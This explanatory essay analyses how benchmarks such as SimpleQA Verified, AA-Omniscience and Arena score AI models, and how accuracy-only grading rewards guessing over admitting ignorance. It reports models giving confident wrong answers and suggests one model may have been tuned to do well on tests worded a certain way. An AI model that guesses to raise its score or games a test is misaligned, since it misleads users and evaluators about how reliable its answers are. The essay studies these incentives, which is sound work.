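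In their results, the choice between accuracy and the F-score matters most for models that abstain a lot. Claude Opus 4 attempted about a third of the questions and got 54% of those right. It ranks seventh of 13 models by F-score and would rank ninth by accuracy. GPT-5 mini beats o4-mini by F-score, 24.6% to 23.4%, but o4-mini has the higher accuracy, 23.0% to 17.3%. The choice can also change the order of models that seldom abstain if their scores are close. GPT-5 leads o3 by 0.4 points on the F-score and trails it by 0.7 on accuracy. Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the questions, so its two scores are nearly equal. It came first on both, so Google had no obvious competitive reason to keep the F-score.

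Two months later, Google no longer included the F-score in its publicity. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* announced that Gemini 3 Pro had scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, "showing great progress on factual accuracy", and 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam. Fortune (2025) reported the 37.5% as a win over GPT-5 Pro. In December, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) called the 72.1% "accuracy". Kalai and colleagues cite the Gemini 3 announcement as an example of headlining accuracy on SimpleQA, contrary to its authors' intentions.

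Google seems to have gained little by this. When Kalai and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro on the original SimpleQA, it got 71% right and about 28% wrong, declining only about one question in a hundred, so its F-score would have been almost the same as its accuracy. Gemini also came well ahead of the other three models in their test when they deducted a point for each wrong answer. Habit explains the choice better than publicity pressure does. Still, buyers would want to know that nearly all of the remaining answers were probably wrong rather than blank, and a single figure of 72.1% hides this.

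The December post also introduced the FACTS Score, Google's new measure of factuality, which is average accuracy over four benchmarks. Averaging needs comparable scores, which is an ordinary reason to use accuracy. One of the four tests facts that a model must recall without searching. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the paper behind the score, requires Wikipedia to support every answer on this test, so a perfect model would never need to abstain. The test also has a secondary figure for accuracy on attempted questions. *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, by Hacks/Hackers, which writes for journalists, notes that GPT-5 declined 13% of the questions and scored 55.7% on all questions and 64.3% on those it attempted, while Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45%. It adds that a newsroom might prefer the model that declines when it lacks the answer.

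Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has no model to sell, but it also dropped the F-score. Its *SimpleQA Verified* page reports the share of correct answers "for interpretability", and Epoch AI also uses the scores in a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI describes abstaining as more desirable than answering wrongly. A wish for simple, comparable numbers can explain why it dropped the F-score, but the cost of grading can't, because its grader still separates wrong answers from abstentions.

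### Why accuracy might keep hallucination alive

Kalai and three co-authors from OpenAI and Georgia Tech built a general argument around this habit. They posted it as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. It begins by explaining why models have gaps to fill.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that the resulting model would produce errors even if the text contained none. Their proof uses the model as a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff and an error otherwise. The rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which this classifier mislabels statements, provided the model is roughly calibrated and errors far outnumber valid statements. The classifier can do well on spelling, which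 follows patterns, but it must often fail on a stranger's birthday, because nothing distinguishes the true date from the other 364.

The paper derives a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts like these. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model can be expected to invent birthdays at least about 20% of the time. The result covers only this early stage of training, so a finished system could avoid the error by looking up the date or saying that it doesn't know.

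When a benchmark measures only accuracy, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than an abstention. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and finished models. According to Kalai and colleagues, a technique that replaces wrong answers with "I don't know" therefore appears to make a model worse if it also loses a few right ones. They doubt that more hallucination benchmarks would help, because a good result on one can't make up for lower scores on all the prominent tests.

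"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks: eight from two leaderboards that combine existing tests, and two popular benchmarks with their own leaderboards. Nine of the ten give essentially no credit for admitting ignorance. These include Humanity's Last Exam, the science test GPQA, the coding test SWE-bench and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The tenth, WildBench, has an AI model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4 points there as an unhelpful reply, while a fair answer containing a hallucination would get 5 or 6.

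The researchers looked at only ten tests and picked the leaderboards themselves. One of the two combined leaderboards had already stopped updating. The other, from Stanford's HELM project, belongs to a much larger collection that includes some questions whose correct answer is "can't be determined". But the ten tests were prominent, and Google and OpenAI had cited several of them in their own reports.

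There is less evidence that scores affect developers' decisions. Kalai and colleagues show that a fix would lower accuracy, but not that any company has shelved one for that reason. Some developers have accepted lower accuracy. Epoch AI found that, when given only the question, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. These rates would be closer together if leaderboards forced every developer to build models that guess.

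### Two small models from OpenAI

OpenAI accepted the same kind of loss when it replaced o4-mini with a newer small model that answered slightly fewer SimpleQA questions correctly but made far fewer errors. For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested both models again and added a condition in which they told the models there was no penalty and asked for a best guess.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
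|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Given only the question, o4-mini is 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini leads by 1.6 points when both models are told that wrong answers carry no penalty. The newer model's lower accuracy on this test apparently came from declining to answer more often, not from having less knowledge.

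The figures also show that GPT-5-mini abstained on questions it would mostly have got wrong. When told to guess, it replaced about 62 abstentions per hundred questions with roughly six right answers and 56 wrong ones. Abstaining was therefore the better choice for anyone who minds an error at least a ninth as much as they value a right answer.

### The experiment with four models

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether a fix for hallucination would improve scores under different scoring rules. They gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The fix was a consistency check in which the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they agree, the system gives the first answer; otherwise it answers "I don't know".

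The next table shows the results with the bare questions. The paper reports accuracy and the score at L = 1. The wrong-answer rate is the difference between those two rounded figures, so it may be off by a point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
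| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, but most people who rely on the answers would still want it. With the check, GPT-5 gave seven fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. Gemini had the worst trade-off, with ten fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones, but a penalty of roughly half a point per error would have made the check worthwhile even there.

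The researchers repeated the test with open rubrics, which included the scoring rule in the question and expressed it as partial credit for abstaining. The table gives the scores converted to the equivalent penalties and multiplied by 100.

| Model | L = 0 | L = 0 with check | L = 1 | L = 1 with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 73 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 51 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 51 | 22 | 26 |
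| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 47 | 14 | 17 |

The check now helped all four models, and it also helped at penalties of 3 and 9. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics give developers a consistent reason to adopt the check.

At L = 0, however, abstaining earns nothing, so the researchers replaced the abstention check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The gains of one or two points in that column therefore come from a second attempt, not from admitting ignorance, and picking the better of two answers might well have raised ordinary accuracy too. The column does show that a developer with such a system loses nothing at L = 0, because the system can detect when to stop abstaining.

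Most of the incentive at higher penalties comes from the penalty itself. When the prompt contained only the question and didn't mention the penalty of 1 (L = 1), the check raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 28 and Gemini's from 43 to 52. Stating the rule added two to five points to scores with the check, and sometimes much more to scores without it. For example, Grok 4's score without the check rose from 2 to 22 at L = 1 when the prompt stated the rule.

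Stating the scoring rule in the prompt also changes what plain accuracy measures. Claude Opus 4.5 trailed GPT-5 by 12 points when the prompt contained only the questions and by four when it also told both models to guess. Two-thirds of the gap therefore came from a difference in how often the models guessed. A test of knowledge should remove a distortion that large, whatever one thinks about penalizing wrong answers.

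### Users who never state the stakes

Kalai and colleagues concede that chatbot users rarely specify a penalty for mistakes, so tests with unstated rules are closer to real use. But they argue that an open rubric measures whether a model can adjust its caution to the stakes when it knows them. They compare models to students, who guess more in exams than in everyday life, and say that today's models always behave as if they were taking an exam.

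The experiment doesn't address the open question of whether models that follow a stated threshold would also follow an unstated one. The models didn't follow the stated thresholds very well. They generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, which correspond to answering only when at least 75% or 90% sure, all four had negative scores without the check. They would have scored higher by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers they gave were right.

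Training may fix some of this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method that teaches models to answer or abstain according to a confidence target in the prompt. An earlier method had the same aim, but its developers reported that it didn't make models behave differently at different targets. A benchmark that states its penalty for wrong answers would at least show which models have learned to adjust when they answer, which accuracy scores can't do.

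### Would people put up with it?

Live Science ran an article by another critic, the academic Wei Xing, under a headline saying that OpenAI's solution would kill ChatGPT "tomorrow". Xing argues that users want confident answers to any question, and that deciding whether an answer is certain enough takes more computation than guessing. Xing also thinks that the business incentives behind consumer AI work against reducing hallucinations, and that cheaper chips won't remove the extra computing cost.

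The point about computation applies to the consistency check, which needs two answers and a judgment instead of one answer. It applies less to a model that has learned to decline on its own. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the bare questions without any check.

Xing may be right about users, but abstention rates on SimpleQA are a poor guide to how often a product would have to disappoint them by saying "I don't know", because the benchmark forbids web search. Haas and colleagues report that models with search tools do almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified. A chatbot that can't answer from memory how many appearances a footballer made for a college team can look it up, and most people would prefer that to a guess or a refusal. Kalai and colleagues expect some questions to remain unanswerable even with search, such as the birthday of someone who never published it. A confident answer to such a question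 would please users only until they learned it was a guess.

An open rubric also doesn't require a product to abstain more. A developer could ship a model that guesses freely in casual conversation and still do well on a test with a stated penalty, if the model follows the instruction. That answers the commercial objection, but it also means scores on such a test might improve while ordinary users see as many hallucinations as before.

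### Which penalty, and who is asking

The right penalty for a wrong answer varies by use, and even OpenAI has not settled on one. Its published guidelines for model behavior rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify by how much. Scoring by accuracy contradicts this ranking because it gives a wrong answer the same score as no answer. Almost any positive penalty would match the guidelines better, which is the strongest argument for changing the rule before anyone agrees on the exact number.

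Kalai and colleagues avoid choosing a single penalty by testing at several, but a leaderboard can't avoid the choice so easily. Without the check, GPT-5 is one point ahead of Grok 4 at L = 0 and four points behind at L = 1. A maintainer would have to pick one of those results for the headline or average them, and averaging requires deciding how much each penalty counts. Anyone who shares Wei's view that a benchmark needs a single number will see this as the main obstacle. It is a problem of adoption more than of principle, since the grading is the same for every penalty, although an open rubric requires a separate run for each one.

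Three of the four authors work or worked for OpenAI, which *Nature* lists as a competing interest. The fourth, Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, declares none. Re-scoring gives little sign that the proposal favors OpenAI. GPT-5 drops from second place to third when the stated penalty rises from 0 to 1 but stays second with the consistency check, and Gemini leads throughout. The researchers published their code, and the experiment cost less than $2,800, so a skeptic could repeat it.

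The argument does suit a developer in a less direct way, because it shifts some of the blame for hallucination from the companies that train models to the people who write tests. OpenAI can train and select its models by any internal score it likes, and it can lead a launch post with a score that penalizes wrong answers, though leaderboards make that commercially awkward.

### Who has adopted it

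Epoch AI's leaderboard, which abandoned the F-score, is the clearest case of a leaderboard stating its rule. On August 27, 2026, Epoch AI began adding an instruction to every SimpleQA Verified question that says there is no penalty for being wrong and asks for a single best guess. It chose the wording with Generality Labs after testing nine versions, and the question alone, on 12 models. Among the models Epoch AI retested, the average share of questions they declined to answer fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI also retired all the scores it had measured without the instruction.

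This is an open rubric with the penalty set to zero. It removes the disadvantage that cautious models had under plain accuracy, so the ranking should now reflect knowledge better. It also hides which models would have been cautious, because almost none of them decline to answer any more. Kalai and colleagues wanted tests at a range of penalties. A leaderboard that runs only the zero-penalty version adopts just part of their proposal, which keeps its numbers simple.

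Others use penalties or partial credit without telling the model the rule. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Kalai and colleagues cite, uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a language model, gives its SimpleQA Verified result as an F-score, on the ground that abstention should be "neither free nor fatal". The testing company Artificial Analysis built an error penalty into its own benchmark, AA-Omniscience, and had to decide how large the penalty should be.

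## A penalty inside a commercial index: Artificial Analysis and AA-Omniscience

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. The company added the test to its Intelligence Index in January 2026. Developers and corporate buyers closely follow this index, which is a weighted average of several benchmarks. The index combines two other figures from the test instead of using the one-point penalty, and their weights determine how much a model gains or loses by guessing.

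### A one-point penalty

AA-Omniscience originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write questions from authoritative sources and to revise or discard ambiguous ones (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Models answer from memory, without web search. Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. On a question about the heating value of coal coke, for example, 24.8 is correct and 25 is partially correct.

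With c correct answers and i incorrect ones out of N questions, the net score is

100 × (c − i) / N.

It runs from −100 to 100, and partial answers and abstentions count as zero. The company first called this figure the Omniscience Index.

Artificial Analysis' launch post, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), justifies the penalty with the argument about guessing that Kalai and colleagues had made two months earlier. The company adds that "factual information should never be made up", whereas a failed attempt at writing code may still be useful.

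The argument supports a penalty but doesn't determine its size. Jackson and colleagues took the idea of a fixed penalty from the SimpleQA paper and say only that theirs equals the reward for a right answer. This makes the score easy to read, since zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. It also means that guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the guess is more than 50% likely to be right, however much an error would harm the user.

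The prompt is only a partial open rubric. It states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better, so it is unclear whether a model that is 60% sure should answer.

A program that never answered would have scored zero and placed fourth among the 36 models tested at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could deduct half a point instead, which would lower the guess threshold to one in three. They add that no real model came close to refusing everything, as even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions. The company has kept the one-point penalty.

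### Three metrics, three winners

Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy and a hallucination rate beside the net score. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all the questions the model didn't answer correctly. At launch, a different model led on each of the three metrics. The wrong-answer counts and the two negative net scores in the table are calculated from the published rates.

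| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31 | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39 | 64% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22 | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49 | 81% | −10 |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, Grok 4 the highest accuracy (narrowly ahead of GPT-5) and Claude 4.5 Haiku the lowest hallucination rate. Haiku gave more wrong answers than right ones, but its hallucination rate was low because it left blank most of the questions it didn't get right.

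Changing the penalty for a wrong answer would produce the same three winners among these models. Grok 4 leads when the penalty is below about 0.4 points, Opus leads from there to about 2.1, and Haiku leads above that. But once the penalty passes about 1.2, a program that never answers outscores all of them.

Both xAI and Anthropic therefore had a first place to announce. Artificial Analysis called the net score its key metric, so it didn't leave the choice of headline entirely to developers. A year later, in November 2026, a different model still led on each metric. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' results page for a revised version of the test, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on net score with 54, Claude Fable 5.1 first on accuracy with 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon first on hallucination rate with 4%.

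### What a hallucination rate of 88% means

Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out just after the benchmark and took the lead with a net score of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed the lead mainly to the model's accuracy. VentureBeat later reported that the model had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%.

The second figure, the 88% hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among the questions Gemini didn't get right. Out of every 100 questions, Gemini got 54 right and about 40 wrong, and those 40 are 88% of the remaining 46. The rate is easy to misread as the share of all its answers that were false. In the specialist press, The Decoder's *Analysts say Google now leads the AI performance race* credited Gemini 3 Pro with 88% accuracy in knowledge tests, which looks like the hallucination rate mislabeled as accuracy.

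The hallucination rate can also rise while a developer's models give fewer false answers. On the original questions, Claude 4.1 Opus gave about 31 wrong answers per hundred in November 2025. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience* results page listed Claude Fable 5.1 with an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43, which implies 24 wrong answers per hundred. Yet Fable's hallucination rate comes to about 73%, compared with 48% for the older model. Fable answered far more questions correctly, so its wrong answers made up a larger share of the remainder.

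At the other extreme, a model can get an excellent rate by answering very few questions. The lowest rate on the September page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about a billion parameters, very few for a language model. The grader also counts an empty response as not attempted, so a model whose responses all failed would have a perfect rate. That may explain why Artificial Analysis showed Claude 4.1 Opus at 0% in March 2026.

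### From equal weights to two to one

The Intelligence Index includes accuracy and the "non-hallucination rate", which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. The company has changed their weights twice.

| Version | Date | Accuracy | Non-hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | 8% | 4% |
| 4.2 and 4.3 | September 2026 | 10% | 5% |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | 10% | 5% |

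Version 4.1 ended the equal split of AA-Omniscience's weight. Artificial Analysis (2026) described a shift towards tasks for AI agents when it announced the version, but that shift doesn't explain the new split. AA-Omniscience's total weight fell only from 12.5% to 12%, so the company could have kept the split equal at 6% each.

The September increase came with version 4.2, when Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight on tests with private questions or answers to 40%, saying this would make gaming harder. AA-Omniscience is one of those tests, and the weights of both its components rose by a quarter. Version 5.0 made many other changes to the index, including adding the coding test FrontierCode, but kept these two weights the same. The company's published methodology does not explain why accuracy counts twice as much as the other component.

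### What the weights reward

Artificial Analysis doesn't publish a guess threshold for the Intelligence Index, but one can be calculated from the formulas and weights. The calculations below are not the company's.

Suppose a model knows 57% of the answers and any guess on the rest would be wrong. The table shows how many points the model would add to its Intelligence Index score under three strategies.

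| Strategy | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Version 4.2 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer nothing | 6.25 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Answer everything | 3.56 | 4.56 | 5.70 |
| Answer only what it knows | 9.81 | 8.56 | 10.70 |

The June change in weights left the best strategy the same but changed how the two bad ones, answering nothing and answering everything, compare. Under equal weights, a model that answered nothing scored higher than one that answered everything, unless the second got every question right. With accuracy weighted two to one, answering everything scores higher for any model that gets more than half the questions right.

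Real models face a finer decision, which is whether to answer one more question when they are unsure. Let m be the share of questions the model doesn't answer correctly, h its hallucination rate, and wA and wH the weights on accuracy and non-hallucination. On a test of N questions, guessing instead of leaving a blank has one of two effects:

- A right guess adds wA/N through accuracy. It also takes away about wH·h/(mN), because the same number of errors is now divided by a smaller number of questions not answered correctly.
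- A wrong guess takes away wH/(mN).

If the guess is right with probability p, the expected gain is positive when

p(wA − wH·h/m) > (1 − p)·wH/m.

Multiplying by m/wH and collecting the terms in p gives

p > 1 / (1 − h + m·wA/wH).

For a model with m = 0.43 and h = 0.04, the threshold was about 72% under equal weights and is about 55% now. Penalties of about 2.6 and 1.2 points per error would set the same thresholds. The Intelligence Index therefore still rewards slightly more caution from this model than the net score does, but much less than it did in January.

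Unlike the net score, the index gives each model a different threshold for guessing. If a model already makes many errors, a guess needs a higher chance of being right to raise its score, and under the equal weights of version 4.0, even a correct answer could lower it. A model much like Gemini 3 Pro might give 54 right answers and 40 wrong ones and leave six blank. If it filled in one blank correctly, its accuracy would rise by one percentage point, but its hallucination rate would rise by almost two, from 87.0% to 88.9%. Its contribution to the index would fall from 4.19 to 4.13 points under version 4.0 and rise by only a few thousandths of a point under the current weights.

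The company could have avoided this by putting the net score into the index. Net scores can be negative, which is awkward in an average of percentages, but adding 100 and dividing by two would put them on a scale from 0 to 100.

The rest of the index gives models little reason to be cautious about facts. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, has a weight of 10% and counts only correct answers. According to Artificial Analysis, its prompt asks for a confidence score, but the index doesn't use it. To score well, a model should therefore guess on every HLE-Diamond question but decline to answer on AA-Omniscience when it is too unsure. Some agentic tests do penalize harmful mistakes. For example, AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for an office task if the agent breaks one of the task's restrictions.

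### Who gained from the new weights

The weights can rank models differently from the net score. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led Claude Opus 4.5 on net score by 13 to 10. But Opus's 43% accuracy and 58% hallucination rate earned it 5.3 points towards the Intelligence Index, compared with Gemini's 4.1. Under the current weights, Opus would earn 6.4 and Gemini 6.0.

A difference of about a point matters because the leading models have close scores. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced that Google was "back as one of the top three labs" with a model that scored 53, level with GPT-6 Astra and one point ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Artificial Analysis estimates the index's margin of error at less than one point either way.

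The change in June helped accurate models that guess a lot, at the expense of more cautious ones. The models that benefited came from several developers, so there is little sign that the company meant to favor one of them. There was also a good reason for the change, even if Artificial Analysis didn't state one. Under the January weights, MiniCPM5-1B would have earned about 6.2 points for its 1% hallucination rate alone, while Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model, would have earned 5.9 from both components together. Few buyers would accept that result. Under the current weights, Fable would earn about 8.1 points, and MiniCPM5-1B would need an accuracy of about 31% to match it.

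Publicity pressure may have played some part, since it would have been hard to promote an index of factual knowledge in which a tiny model that declined to answer most questions outranked the leading models. But that ranking would also have been a poor measure of factual knowledge, so the company had reason to change it regardless of publicity.

### Google's hallucination rates

The hallucination rates of Google's models changed the most in these figures. Gemini 3 Pro attracted bad publicity for its rate of 88%. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* led with that smaller model's tendency to invent answers and gave its rate as 91%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, which puts it at about 50%. By November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4%.

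The last figure comes from the revised test of 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy, dropped the 600 it had published and added new ones. It warns against comparing scores across versions, but the revision probably explains little of Google's fall. Claude Fable 5.1 was tested on both versions, and its hallucination rate works out at roughly 73% on the old one and 69% on the new one.

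Gemini 3.1 Pro's net score was 20 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, almost entirely because it declined to answer more often instead of answering wrongly. Its net score of 33 in March 2026 and hallucination rate of about 50% imply an accuracy of about 55%, almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. Under the weights at the time, the lower hallucination rate was worth about 2.4 points on the Intelligence Index, more than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's four-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6.

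Argon, by contrast, probably gave up some correct answers to reach its 4% rate. It wasn't among the top three on net score, where third place scored 46. Because it made so few errors, its accuracy must therefore have been below about 49%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and an accuracy of roughly 59%. Carbon does better on the company's own key metric, although Argon's 4% rate is more striking.

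### Did the metric cause the change?

The timing fits, since Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro within months of Artificial Analysis adding the hallucination rate to its index. The model's improvement was also concentrated in what the new component measured. Google had more to gain than its rivals because Gemini 3 Pro had earned less than one of the component's 6.25 points.

Even so, developers had other reasons to reduce hallucination. Customers complain about false answers whether or not a benchmark counts them, and researchers had also been raising the problem. The index's direct incentive was also limited. When Argon arrived, Artificial Analysis listed "lower hallucinations" first among the reasons for the model's gains. But the hallucination rate had a weight of only 5% in the index, so cutting it from 50% to zero could have added only 2.5 of the 23 points by which Argon beat Gemini 3.1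 Pro.

Anthropic faced the same weights, but the hallucination rate of its top-scoring models rose from 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus to 58% for Opus 4.5 and about 73% for Fable 5.1, although the number of wrong answers fell overall. Fable 5.1 still led the Intelligence Index in early September 2026. If the index had strongly influenced how every developer trains its models, Anthropic would probably have tried harder to keep its early advantage in hallucination rate.

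A result on a different test suggests that Gemini 3.1 Pro's caution depends on the prompt. When Epoch AI gave it SimpleQA Verified questions without instructions, it declined only 2% of them. On AA-Omniscience, where the prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, it declined about half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Google may have trained the model to follow such instructions in general, which would be useful, or to do well on tests worded like this one. Either way, people who don't include such an instruction may see a much smaller improvement than the hallucination rate suggests.

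The public record doesn't show whether Google used AA-Omniscience or something like it to select Gemini 3.1 Pro. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, who lists Intelligence Index scores beside descriptions of models' designs, warns that a difference in score can't show which design choice caused it. The metric probably added to existing pressure on Google, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

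Developers' choices about what to publish are easier to observe. Google announced Gemini 3 with its accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, and the model card gave no specific hallucination figures, according to The Decoder. Anthropic, whose models then guessed less, reported a net score for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company thus used a metric that suited its model. By October 2026, Google had the best hallucination rate, but its launch of Argon apparently gave other results more prominence. *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, counted 19 rows in Google's comparison table, with Argon alone in first place on 13. The only headline claim it could check against outside testing concerned the Vals Index, a different composite.

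### What the company's independence covers

Like Arena, the site that ranks models by votes, Artificial Analysis earns money from evaluation work. It sells subscriptions to its research and runs private benchmarks for AI companies. Its founders say nobody can pay for a place on the public rankings.

The company says it conducts all its evaluations independently, under the same conditions for every model. To support that claim, it keeps most AA-Omniscience questions private, so developers can't easily train on them, and it publishes its prompts, formulas and weights. Anyone can therefore calculate how a change in the weights affects the ranking, even when the company doesn't explain the change.

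Outsiders can't check the grading of private questions in the same way. Models from companies on the leaderboard write and grade the test, which could introduce unintended bias. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 might favor OpenAI's models, although GPT-5 did badly on net score at launch. The first grader was one of Google's Gemini models. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced a later Gemini grader with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in August and reported that rankings across the Intelligence Index stayed largely the same.

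Artificial Analysis also decides when to update its index. In September 2026, it said it had held back changes to keep the index stable during major model launches. It didn't hold back version 5.0 the next month, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro lost its fourth place as a result. The company had been planning that version for months, so there is no reason to think it was aimed at Moonshot. But a fixed update calendar would prevent such suspicion and let developers know in advance which scoring rule will apply to their next model.

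## Votes as scores: Chatbot Arena, style control and private testing

Arena scores models by visitors' votes, without an answer key like the one Artificial Analysis uses to mark factual answers. A visitor types any request, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or for a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It opened as Chatbot Arena in 2023, later became LMArena and has been called Arena since early 2026.

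*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the site's builders, argues that the site collects fresh, varied prompts that reflect real use. Few multiple-choice tests can offer that, which helps explain why the industry adopted the site so quickly. But voters often can't tell whether a reply is correct, so the ratings measure which replies people like.

Chatbot Arena's founders belonged to LMSYS, a research group that grew out of UC Berkeley. LMSYS's own model, Vicuna, was at the top of the first leaderboard, which appeared in the group's *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Voting was blind, so LMSYS had little room to favor its model.

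### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, avoids this by giving each model a rating and assuming that the gap between two ratings determines who is likely to win. On Arena's scale, model A beats model B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. On April 17, 2025, according to a leaderboard that Willison reproduced, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was first with 1439 points and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o-latest had 1407. The gap of 32 points makes the exponent −0.08. Ten to that power is 0.83, so the probability is 1/1.83, or 54.6%. If voters compared the top two models 100 times, they would prefer the leader only about 55 times. A gap of 100 points corresponds to 64%, and a gap of 400 to 91%.

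The site fits all the ratings together, choosing the set that makes the recorded votes most probable, so it can compare models that were never paired. If A beats B in 60% of their battles, its odds are 1.5 to 1. If B does equally well against C, multiplying the odds gives A odds of 2.25 to 1 against C, or a predicted win rate of 69%. This fails when preferences are circular and C beats A, for example if C's chatty style appeals to people who dislike A's.

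The number of votes limits how precise a rating can be. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error after n votes is about 347/√n points. That is 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6 points after 3,325, the number Gemini 2.5 Flash had received by April 17. The site gave Flash a 95% interval from 13 points below its score to 10 above, about what the formula predicts.

### Why the site left Elo

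Chatbot Arena first used Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was an upset. The final ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose two models start at 1000 and play each other twice, with at most 32 points transferred per game, a common setting in chess. If each wins once, the winner of the first game ends at 998.5 and the winner of the second ends at 1001.5.

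Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline. A fixed version of a language model shouldn't change, so an old vote is as informative as a new one. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that a rating updated after every battle can follow a changing population but never settles on a true value, while a rating fitted to all the votes can settle if a true value exists. LMSYS announced the switch to Bradley-Terry in December 2023.

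Outside researchers have since compared several rating systems. According to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), Elo rankings depended heavily on the settings. Bradley-Terry had no such settings, but it was accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. Otherwise, a new model could look too strong. Glicko, which is used in e-sports, tended to give the most consistent results.

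LMArena changed its calculation in July 2025 so that votes on frequently shown models counted for less. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, this widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. Statistical concerns explain the change better than publicity pressure does, because a company that only wanted striking announcements would have had little reason to make first place harder to claim.

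### Taking out length and formatting

In August 2024, LMSYS published a second ranking that tried to remove the effect of style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) opens by asking why OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low, when people's experience suggested otherwise. Its answer was to add four measures to the Bradley-Terry calculation: the length of the reply and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The log-odds that A beats B then become

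(β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

Each β is a model's strength, each z is a style difference between the two replies, and each γ is the weight voters seem to give that difference. The site ranks models by β alone, so the ranking in effect estimates which model would win if both replies had the same length and formatting.

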